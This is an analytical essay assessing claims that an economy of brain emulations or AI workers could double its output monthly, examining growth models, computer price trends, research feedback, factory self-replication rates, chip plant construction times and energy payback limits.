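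Trammell and Korinek classify growth models by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily capital, including machine workers, can replace human labour. When this elasticity is 1 or less, output grows in the long run only if technology keeps making labour more productive, which is roughly the situation today. When it is above 1, capital can drive growth by itself. The simplest case is perfect substitution, where total output is the sum of what machines and people produce. Growth then depends on how many new machines a machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially if that number is fixed, and growth accelerates if technology steadily raises it.

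They also describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human labor, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If the elasticity in the consumer industries is exactly 1, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate. With a capital share of one-third, machines that double every month would double consumption every three months. If the elasticity is below 1, consumption hardly grows even as the machines multiply.

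Hanson assumes that ems can substitute almost perfectly for human labour, but machines could also reach that point gradually. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour may complement each other at any given level of automation, but growing stocks of data and capital keep expanding the set of tasks that machines can do. Runaway growth in output is still possible because labour eventually becomes almost unnecessary.

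When Trammell and Korinek add natural resources that take a fixed share of income, growth no longer accelerates without limit. It settles at a steady rate, though a much higher one than today's.

### Does it depend on exact constant returns?

All these calculations assume that doubling every input exactly doubles output. Samuel Hammond criticizes that assumption in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In an AK model, the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to the rate technology allows, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Hammond calls this a "knife edge" and regards the forecasts of explosive growth as a trivial consequence of it.

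He is right about the final outcome, but an exponent slightly below 1 can take a very long time to matter. The next table starts from the original example, where a worker costs $10,000 and output grows 116% a year, and lowers the exponent on total capital. It shows how long growth stays above 30% a year with technology fixed, and how much output rises in that time.

| Exponent on total capital | Output after doubling every input | Years of growth above 30% | Total rise in output |
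|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | no end | no end |
| 0.95 | 1.93 times | 41 | 3 billion times |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | 21 | 31,000 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 10 | 100 times |
| 0.68 | 1.60 times | 6 | 12 times |

Even a returns-to-scale exponent of 0.8 allows a decade of explosive growth and a hundredfold rise in output. With an exponent of 0.95, output would grow far past any limit that energy or materials are likely to set. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require an exponent of exactly 1, but the exponent determines how long the growth lasts. There is less room for diminishing returns when workers are expensive. If each one costs $100,000, growth starts at 17% a year and slows from there.

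The exponent depends mostly on inputs that investment can't increase, such as land. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, the exponent would be 0.95, and long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technological progress. When capital is the only input that investment can increase, growth is 1.5 times that rate. With progress of 1% a year, an exponent of 0.95 means output would eventually double every three and a half years. But the resource share would rise if the economy ran short of something it could not replace.

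Hammond also doubts that returns to scale measured today would hold in an economy many times larger, and nobody has data to settle that. The usual argument for constant returns, called replication, is that a second factory with identical machines and workers and an equally good site should produce as much as the first. The argument is strong for the economy's first few doublings and gets weaker as good sites run out.

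Much of Hammond's other evidence concerns output per person, such as the low pay of guest workers in Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants has made each additional one worth little to employers. In the worked example, output per worker also falls, from $170,000 to $18,000, as hardware gets cheaper. Total output still grows quickly because the number of workers grows even faster. Hammond himself writes that accumulating inputs can raise total output in the long run, but not output per head.

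The dispute is therefore partly about whose consumption counts. If ems are consumers, the economy can grow by adding ems who live as the existing ones do. If only human consumption counts, each person has to consume far more, and more copies of today's goods may not be worth much to them. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection but answer that, even without new technology, most people could consume far more before they lived like the richest people today. Output could therefore rise by a few factors of ten, but an economy doubling every month would reach that limit within about a year.

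## What do cheaper computers and faster innovation add?

The calculations so far held technology fixed, so growth lasted only if doubling every input came close to doubling output. In the growth model that gives his 18-month figure, Hanson deliberately assumes that returns diminish even when investors can build workers. Lasting growth therefore has to come from better technology, and most of it comes from cheaper computers.

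### The model step by step

The model's production function has one more input than the earlier formula:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education and training), and L is labour. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U (L = H + U), so a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person, while an ordinary computer makes people more productive. A unit of computing hardware costs P whether it becomes an ordinary computer or a machine worker.

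Investors therefore choose between ordinary computers and machine workers. Either must earn enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer hardware gets cheaper. If interest is 6% and computer prices fall 35% a year, a $10,000 computer must earn about $4,100 a year. While hardware is expensive, a machine worker would not earn enough to cover these costs, so investors buy only ordinary computers and put them to their most valuable uses. As prices fall they buy more, until one more ordinary computer earns no more than a worker's wage. From then on they buy both, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

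To get the growth rate, let g be the growth of output, a the growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. On a steady path, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow at g + p, because the same spending buys more of them every year. Before machine workers arrive,

g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p), so g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

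Once machine workers far outnumber people, labour also grows at g + p, and the equation becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. The first equation gives growth of 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, which doubles output in 16 years. The second gives 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45% a year, which doubles output in a little over 18 months. The numerator grows fivefold because workers now get cheaper as computers do, and the denominator halves because labour now grows with the economy. The number of machine workers rises at about 80% a year, so output per worker halves every two years.

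If some jobs stay exclusively human, for example because customers value being served by a real person, human labour keeps part of its share of income. With a remaining human share of 0.05, growth is 31% a year and output doubles in 27 months. The effect is mild partly because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work at 1.

Hanson's other variant raises all three shares by 20% and lowers general technology growth to keep today's growth rate the same. Output then doubles in under six months. The next table continues this exercise.

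| Shares | Sum of the three shares | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's values | 0.77 | 18 months |
| 20% larger | 0.92 | 5.5 months |
| 25% larger | 0.96 | 2.6 months |
| 28% larger | 0.99 | 1 month |
| 30% larger | 1.00 | no steady rate |

A sum of 0.77 is low. If natural resources, which earn 5% of income, were the only input that investment could not increase, the sum would be 0.95 and output would double in three and a half months.

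Hanson's split between labour and other capital is also cautious for ems. He keeps α at 0.25 by counting skills as ordinary capital, which gets no cheaper, but copying an em also copies its skills. If two-thirds of the 0.77 is skilled labour that investors can copy, the doubling time drops to under ten months.

### Where the 45% comes from

Nearly all of the growth comes from the assumption that a worker's price falls as fast as the price of computing. If computer prices stayed constant, the first equation would give growth of 2.9% a year and the second 4.3%, so being able to build workers would still raise growth by half. There could be a temporary burst if hardware were already cheap, but the economy would eventually double every 16 years. When computer prices do fall, their decline accounts for about 90% of the fraction's numerator. For output to double every month at Hanson's shares,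 computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks.

Hanson's two-year halving time for computer prices has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3). It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years with one such jump are a short basis for a trend, and older estimates collected by Epoch AI include doubling times of 2.3 and 4.4 years.

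Memory has improved much more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the chips' computing speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, depending on numerical precision, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Release prices doubled every five years. At those rates, computing speed per dollar doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, but memory per dollar doubles only about every ten. An emulation has to store the state of a whole brain and update it many times a second, so memory may well determine what it costs.

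Software could lower the price much faster. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because of better hardware, better algorithms and market forces. Emulations may not get cheaper as quickly, because they have to reproduce a particular brain, while AI developers can use any method that reaches the score. Programmers could make an emulation's cell models more efficient, and might find large savings at first, but Hanson assumes they understand too little about the brain to redesign it.

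The next table puts each of these trends into Hanson's equation and leaves his other inputs unchanged.

| What sets the price of a worker | Price halves every | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that gets no cheaper | never | 16 years |
| Memory | about 10 years | 5.5 years |
| Computing, slowest older estimate | 4.4 years | 3 years |
| Computing, Hanson's assumption | 2 years | 18 months |
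| AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 16 months (13 to 21) |
| Fixed AI benchmark score | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 4 months |

A long-run trend in chip prices may not hold during a boom. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 chip rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to a sudden rise in demand for AI. Investors who wanted billions of ems would put far more pressure on supply.

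Even if chips keep getting cheaper, the other equipment an em needs may not. Suppose an em needs a $10,000 computer and $1,000 of other equipment that never gets cheaper. After ten years of Hanson's trend, the computer costs about $310. The total now falls slowly because most of it is the other equipment, and growth has dropped to roughly half its initial rate or less. An em that needs a robot body would reach this point much sooner.

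### Depreciation and delay

In Hanson's model, capital never wears out, and new capital is ready for use at once. Neither assumption affects the 45% growth rate, because under diminishing returns, technology determines how fast the economy eventually grows. Saving, depreciation and delays affect the size of the economy at any given time. Under the fixed-technology rule, all three also change the growth rate.

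Delays can still have a large effect on the economy's size. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the biggest data centres take about two years to build. If all capital took that long, and people invested the same fractions of output as before, output would still eventually grow at 45%, but about eight and a half years behind the path without delays. The model is therefore a poor guide to the first years of an em economy. If Hanson is right that the era lasts only a year or two, the economy might never reach the steady rate.

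Hanson thinks his figures are probably too low, because he assumed strongly diminishing returns and a fixed rate of innovation. In his model, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years, even when the economy has become hundreds of times larger. At present, computer prices halve about eight times in the time it takes output to double. In an economy that doubles every 18 months, they would halve less than once per doubling.

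### Learning by doing

To let innovation respond to growth, Hanson adds learning by doing, the idea that producers get better at making things as they gain experience. General technology rises with all the output produced so far, raised to a power φ, and computer prices fall with all the computer use so far, raised to a power ψ. He chooses the two powers to reproduce the original example before machine workers arrive, which gives φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89. With these values, each doubling of experience raises general technology by 17% and lowers the price of computers by 46%. The growth equation becomes

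g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where α is now the share of jobs that people still do and γ includes the jobs that machines have taken over. Population growth is the only outside source of growth left. The bottom of the fraction shows how much diminishing returns still hold back the feedback from output to technology. As it gets close to zero, growth becomes extremely fast, and below zero no steady rate exists, so growth keeps accelerating.

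A small increase in automation can speed up growth abruptly. Hanson calculates that lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and that at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. In his original model, the same drop to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only to 14 years.

| Human labour share | Doubling time with learning by doing |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years |
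| 0.245 | 8 years |
| 0.242 | 2.8 years |
| 0.241 | 13 months |
| 0.2405 | 11 weeks |
| 0.2404 | 2 weeks |
| 0.24 | no steady rate |

Labour shares between 0.245 and 0.24 are enough to produce every doubling time that Hanson has forecast, from years to weeks. No statistical office can measure the labour share to the third or fourth decimal place, and the other inputs are no more certain. Rounding φ and ψ to two decimals changes the doubling time from 13 months to about 15. A modeller can thus get almost any doubling time from this equation with inputs that nobody could tell apart in practice. If such a model gave a doubling time of two weeks, it would not really support the two weeks that Hanson extrapolated from history.

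The calibration is also doubtful. It implies that steady growth ends once machines take over about 4% of labour's share, long before anyone could emulate a brain. This results from its high value of ψ, and recent data suggest a lower one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. If experience explained all of that improvement, ψ would be about 0.44. With that value, and nothing else changed, steady growth would end only when the human share fell to about 0.12. But the model would then no longer reproduce today's growth rate, and the AI boom may be a poor guide to how computer makers learn. The lower value delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, since ems could take over nearly all jobs.

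In *Data-Driven Automation*, experience is data. Each task generates data as a by-product, and these data can also help with similar tasks. Growth in that model runs away even if extra data help less and less, because data don't wear out. Ems would depend less on this process for their basic skills, because they start with what the original person knew.

### More researchers, harder ideas

Technology also improves because people do research, and ems could greatly increase the number of researchers. This is central to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. He argues that the feedback loop between population, ideas and output broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. Machines that can do research would restore the loop, because output could again pay for more minds.

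Economists usually model growth without such machines as *semi-endogenous*, meaning that each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Progress then stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. Davidson expects slower growth if the number of researchers levels off with the population, and he considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century. The experts in a survey he cites expected neither. On average, they forecast that output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them put at least a 90% probability on growth below 5%. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI or the long acceleration before 1900, and the experts rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

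The strength of the restored loop depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper that Philip Trammell cites on Epoch AI's podcast, estimates that research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity over the past century. Suppose that in Hanson's model research effort grows as fast as output, and computer prices still halve every two years. If research has to grow ten times as fast as technology, output doubles in about a year. If it has to grow six times as fast, output doubles in under six months. Below about 4.3 times, which includes the historical estimate of three, there is no steady growth rate. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, as long as the economy can keep adding researchers.

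In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out a more general condition for explosive growth in an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps research in others, as when better chips speed up work on software, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates without limit if these two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output became infinite within six years when software research was fully automated and 5% of tasks elsewhere were. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

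The six-year figure depends on how fast AI software has been improving, and emulations may not improve that way. Copied researchers could still work on chips, factories or other kinds of AI, so the general condition applies to an economy of emulations even if the six-year figure doesn't.

These models also assume that a sudden increase in researchers can speed up progress by any amount. Trammell thinks this must be wrong. He gives the example of adding more and more engineers to improve an assembly line. Each engineer may help, but there is a limit to how much any number of them can achieve in five minutes, because they have to divide the work and tell each other what they have found. The estimate of three comes from a century in which research effort grew by only a few percent a year, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the number of researchers doubles every few months.

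A limit of this kind would make growth steady again instead of accelerating. If general technology could never improve by more than 10% a year, output would double every ten months under Hanson's original equation. For output to double every month, technology would have to improve about sixfold every year, assuming the same shares and computer prices.

Trammell adds that the limit could be lower for human teams than for machine minds, which might grow larger instead of more numerous. Hanson's ems can't do that, because nobody knows how to merge or enlarge them. But for the price of many ordinary copies, an owner can run one very fast researcher, who can use each result in the next step without coordinating with anyone. Speed that adds little to ordinary output could therefore matter a lot in mathematics or software design, and much less where researchers have to wait for an experiment.

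Lack of profit could also slow innovation. In Schumpeterian models, firms pay for research because a patent or secret gives them a temporary monopoly. If rivals overtake each invention within weeks, it may never earn back its cost. Trammell sees signs of this among AI companies, whose customers switch as soon as a competitor releases a better model. Still, he thinks models that focus on a shortage of researchers are closer to the truth. An em economy could reward invention in other ways, but its owners and governments would have to set them up.

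Trammell's reading of older history is more favourable to ems. Over the very long run, population estimates suggest that twice as many people improved technology about twice as fast, with little sign that ideas were getting harder to find. He warns against comparing that period with the last century, because growth in the earlier period mostly meant supporting more people, while modern growth mostly means new and better goods. An em economy would resemble the older one in that much of its growth would come from making more workers of the same kind. Its researchers might find it easier to cut the cost of making those workers than to invent new products. The population data are poor, so this evidence is only suggestive.

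Hanson expects fairly little from more researchers. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, that countries which spend more on research don't clearly grow faster, and that in some measured cases progress rises only with about the square root of the number of researchers. In those cases, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about ten times faster. As an example, he suggests that half of an em economy's growth could come from innovation and half from making more ems.

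For an economy that doubles every month, that would mean six doublings a year from innovation. This is about 90 times the present rate if innovation accounts for most growth today. Under the square-root rule, reaching that rate would take about 8,100 times as much research effort, even if ideas got no harder to find. If research kept a constant share of output, the economy would have to double monthly for 13 months before it could fund that much research. Unless research got a much larger share from the start, most of the growth in the first year of monthly doubling would have to come from making more ems and equipment.

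## How quickly can factories copy themselves?

Copying an em's file takes little time, but each copy needs chips, a building to house them and sometimes a robot body. The factories that make these things depend on other factories for machine tools, steel and concrete. So an em economy can keep doubling only about as fast as its factories and equipment, taken together, can reproduce themselves.

A machine's earnings are a poor guide to how quickly factories can copy themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, values a humanoid robot's work at about $260,000 a year, assuming $30 an hour around the clock. A robot that cost $30,000 would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the number of robots could double every six weeks only if the factories that build them and the mines and mills that supply those factories also doubled that fast.

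### Growth rates from industry accounts

Binder uses the US input-output tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. Other government data show the equipment and buildings each sector uses and how fast they wear out.

The method is easiest to follow in an economy with a single good that serves as both material and machinery. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, needs *b* dollars of capital, and wears out *d* dollars of that capital. Whatever remains can become new capital, so

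growth rate = (1 − a − d) / b

With made-up values of 50 cents of materials, 70 cents of capital and 7 cents of wear, the economy grows 61% a year and doubles in 1.1 years.

With 398 sectors, the three numbers become three tables, A, B and D, and output becomes a list x with one entry per sector:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is each sector's output, and the right side shows its uses: materials, replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. Binder looks for the mix of sectors that gives the highest growth rate g when people consume nothing. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

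The result depends on how many hours the plants run. The table's emergency schedule assumes every plant is staffed day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, while the last row assumes no stops.

| Schedule | Growth per year, free labour | Doubling time, free labour | Doubling time with robots and computers | Doubling time if those cost 10 times as much |
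|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours and output | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 77% | 0.90 years | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 85% | 0.82 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 138% | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Running machines for longer might wear them out sooner. Binder bases his depreciation rates on the ages at which firms retire their assets, and he assumes that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower on the emergency schedule and 9 points lower with no stops, which would barely change the doubling times. The actual reduction is probably between zero and these figures, because buildings and pipelines mostly decay with age while machines with moving parts wear with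 use. The official rates he uses also include obsolescence, which would not happen in an economy with fixed technology, so in that respect Binder overstates depreciation.

The middle estimates assume a $30,000 robot body and a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second for each working brain. In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in these costs lowers growth on the emergency schedule from 79% to 46%, although he writes in a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that such an increase would not change the growth rate significantly. An emulation might need a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, which is outside the range he tested.

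Construction time slows growth further. Binder estimates that capital sits idle for about half the construction period on average, since builders add materials throughout. If this delay is one year for buildings, growth on the emergency schedule falls from 79% to 60%, and if it is two years, growth falls to 49%. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder's fullest estimate assumes a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and also allows for costlier mining and energy. Output then doubles in 1.2 years on the emergency schedule, or nine months with no stops.

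These figures are much closer to Hanson's 18 months than to his one month. They rest on better evidence than most growth models because the purchases and capital stocks are measured, but the robots and the performance of a whole economy that never stops have not been measured.

They describe an economy very unlike today's, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%. During the transition, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years for its first doubling and two for the next. Hanson expects the whole em era to last a year or two, so it could end before today's industry had reorganised for fast growth.

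The forum member who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks the analysis is good evidence that such growth is possible but doesn't help much in judging how likely it is. That seems right, because the von Neumann rate is the maximum for given production methods and assumes that firms build whatever the calculation requires.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively estimates that robots would take about a year to double in number once AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The estimate comes from two rough calculations and assumes that physical technology stays as it is today.

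One estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. This leaves out the cost of human labour, estimated at roughly half of the total, but round-the-clock operation is expected to more than make up for that. If very capable AI managers could also raise productivity two to four times, the estimate would fall to a year or less.

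Without that last adjustment, which is a guess, the answer stays near two years. Compounding would shorten it to about 1.4 years, because new capital can help make more capital before the two years are up, but depreciation would lengthen it. The calculation covers only manufacturing, and the mines and power stations that supply it would have to grow too.

The other approach starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night might do three times as much, and one that also has the skill of the best workers might do six times as much. That robot would earn $240,000 a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

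But today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. A manufacturer that expects to use a factory for ten years includes a tenth of its cost in the price of each year's robots. If the number of robots doubles every year, the price of each year's robots has to cover a whole new factory, so that part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar think these costs raise the doubling time to between one and two years. They then suppose that half the cost of a robot may be human thinking, which AI would do almost for free, and this lowers their estimate to about a year or less. They put less weight on this approach than on the other.

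Their estimate of "about a year" is not firm. The main text gives a year, rather than a month or a decade, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, although the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

The agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it looks, because the two projects share much of their data and the idea of comparing factories with their output, which Davidson and Hadshar credit to Binder and a colleague.

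### Getting below a year

Running factories continuously is the best-documented way to speed up growth. The Census Bureau surveys manufacturers about their normal output, their full capacity and what they could produce in a national emergency. By Binder's figures, running nonstop instead of on current schedules cuts the doubling time from 1.1 years to six months. Firms can make that gain only once, because a factory can't run more than 168 hours a week.

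Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is worth paying for today, but if the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in that time, so the machine is a negligible part of total capital for most of its life. In the one-good example, suppose capital costs 50 cents per dollar of yearly output instead of 70, but loses 20% of its value each year instead of 10%. Growth rises from 61% to 80%, and the doubling time falls from about 13 months to 10. Binder thinks changes like this to production methods would speed up growth considerably. We can only guess how much cheaper engineers could make real machines and buildings, because no economy has ever had a reason to try it on this scale.

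In the same example, if materials cost 50 cents per dollar of output, a monthly doubling would require firms to produce each dollar of annual output with only about 6 cents of capital, less than a tenth of the original amount.

Experience might eventually reduce the cost that far. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve, and judge that robots need between one and five doublings. They assume that robots multiply twice as fast when they cost half as much to make. The next table applies their rule, starting from a first doubling that takes a year.

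| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double monthly | Increase in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 16 times |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 2,000 times |
| 5 | 7 years | 260,000 times |

Even in the fastest case, monthly doubling begins only after two years of slower growth. The underlying experience curves are based on measurements, but of products such as chemicals and energy equipment in an economy growing by a few percent a year. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit their growth. When they extend the curves until robots use about 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the most favourable curve gives a doubling time of less than a second, so the method clearly fails at some point before then.

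Smaller machines might copy themselves faster, because at the same cutting speed a tool one-fifth as long crosses its work in a fifth of the time. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposes shrinking an ordinary machine shop of 6,250 kilograms to a fifth of its length. The shrunken shop would be a 50-kilogram metal shed, about a metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build a copy of itself in about a month.

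Nobody has built this machine, and Feynman expects it to take many years of work. It would import its electronics, and the AI controlling it would run mostly in a distant data centre. Readers objected that modern industry uses carbide cutting tools and plastic parts because they are cheaper, so a shop that used steel instead might be less efficient than the economy it was meant to outgrow.

Living things show that faster copying is physically possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat these times as rough limits on how fast robots might eventually multiply. They chose animals with brains because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build complicated machines.

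The biological times are measured, but they are a loose analogy for factories. A fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made and builds only more flies, while an industrial economy starts with ore and has to make thousands of products. Reproduction time also rises with the fourth root of an organism's mass, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. If machines followed the same rule, cutting their reproduction time from a year to a month would mean making them about 20,000 times lighter.

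### Hanson's factories

Hanson's estimate of a one-month doubling time in *The Age of Em* rests partly on his claim that factories can produce their own mass in weeks or months. But mass can be a misleading measure of how fast factories copy themselves. Feynman believes his machine could be 98% steel and lubricant by weight, but he grants that the remaining 2% is worth far more per kilogram, and it includes the electronics that the machine can't make. A shop might produce its own weight in steel parts every month while the supply of chips took years to double.

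The value of a factory's output can be similarly misleading. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant where robots built other robots, with no one present for one or two of its three daily shifts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant was expected to produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year, enough to match its cost in six and a half months. But that figure included materials and parts from other companies. Fanuc planned to reach $300 million a year within five years, doubling output about every 2.4 years.

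Hanson's range of weeks to months is therefore plausible for a workshop or a final assembly plant that can buy whatever it needs. It supports a monthly doubling of the whole economy only if every supplier can multiply as quickly. Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and gives a doubling time closer to a year with present production methods.

An em economy could do without much of what people consume. Elias Hakansson, a reader who replied to Caplan at Econlib, argued that an em needs only hardware, electricity and real estate with a network connection, and that it seemed perfectly reasonable for these to double every month. But Binder's maximum rate already leaves out consumer goods, so doing without them wouldn't raise it, and electricity and chips are among the hardest things to expand quickly.

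### Chip plants

Chip production is probably the slowest of the feedback loops described in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which also include better software and better chip designs. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took from April 2022 to December 2024. Permits take some of the time in such projects, but builders also have to finish extremely clean rooms, install hundreds of specialised machines and adjust the process until most of the chips work. The companies that make those machines would have to expand too.

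A long construction time matters more when the economy grows quickly, because the money could have multiplied elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose investors spread their spending evenly over the construction period, and other investments grow as fast as the economy. If construction lasts n doubling times, the cost of the finished plant, including the growth that investors gave up, is higher than its building cost by a factor of

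(2^n − 1) / (0.693 × n)

| Construction time | Economy doubles in 18 months | Economy doubles in a year | Economy doubles in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months (TSMC, Arizona) | 2.5 | 4.3 | 150 billion |
| 32 months (TSMC, Kumamoto) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 190 million |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 490 |
| 168 days (Tesla, Shanghai) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 12 |

Chip plants are unlikely to prevent a yearly doubling, because data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy. Investors could therefore pay several times as much for chips and order plants years ahead. Avoiding a chip shortage would be harder if emulations needed far more computing than he assumes, since chips would then be a large part of all capital, or at the start of an unexpected boom, when nobody would have ordered the plants in time.

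The economy could not double every month if construction times were anything like today's. To limit the increase in cost to a factor of 1.4, builders would have to finish a chip plant in a month. Even in a finished plant, an advanced chip takes about three months to make, so if demand doubled every month, plants would have to start eight times as many chips as they finished.

The number of ems could grow faster for a while if they took over existing chips. If the world had eight times as many suitable chips as the first ems needed, the number of ems could double every month for three months before the chips ran out.

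## When would energy, heat and materials stop the growth?

Some physical limits cap how fast an economy can grow, however small it is. For example, power sources can't multiply faster than they produce the energy needed to build more of them. Other limits cap the economy's size, because the Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight and contains a fixed amount of copper. These size limits have little effect until the economy gets close to them, but an economy that doubles every month will get close soon.

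### Energy payback time

The *energy payback time* of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as its builders spent on it. If all the energy from existing sources went into building new ones, then

growth rate = 1 / payback time

If all their energy went into making new panels, solar panels with an energy payback time of one year could multiply at a continuous rate of 100% a year, doubling in number in a little over eight months. If only a fifth of the energy went into new panels, doubling would take about three and a half years. Doubling every month would require a payback time of at most 44 days, even with all the energy going into new panels.

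Most published payback times are around a year. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for silicon panels on European roofs and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride panels. The payback time also depends on the site, according to calculations by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE reported in pv magazine (2021). For wind, *Life Cycle Assessment of electricity production from an onshore V163-4.5MW wind plant*, by the turbine's maker, Vestas, gives six months, and evwind's *Life cycle analysis of a wind turbine* reports 13 months for Vestas' much larger V236 turbine.

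| Source | Energy payback time | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels, Canada | 1.42 years | 12 months |
| Silicon panels, Europe | 1.2 years | 10 months |
| Cadmium telluride panels, Europe | 0.9 years | 7.5 months |
| Silicon panels, India | 0.44 years | 3.7 months |
| Vestas V236 wind turbine | 13 months | 9 months |
| Vestas V163 onshore wind plant | 6 months | 4.2 months |

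Solar payback times would probably be longer in an economy that ran only on solar power. Analysts usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. The 2025 edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* assumes a conversion efficiency of 35% in its historical comparison, so each unit of solar electricity counts as 2.9 units of fuel. This conversion doesn't affect the payback time if panel factories run on electricity, because analysts convert that electricity in the same way. But where a factory burns gas for heat, solar electricity might have to replace the gas one for one, and the payback time could be up to 2.9 times as long. The Indian payback time is short partly because an inefficient local grid raises the credit each panel gets.

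Storage also adds to the energy needed. In 2013, Weissbach included the pumped storage that solar and wind need, and rated nuclear, hydroelectric, coal and gas plants about ten times as effective as solar or wind. Panels have improved since then, but the figures in the table still leave out overnight storage.

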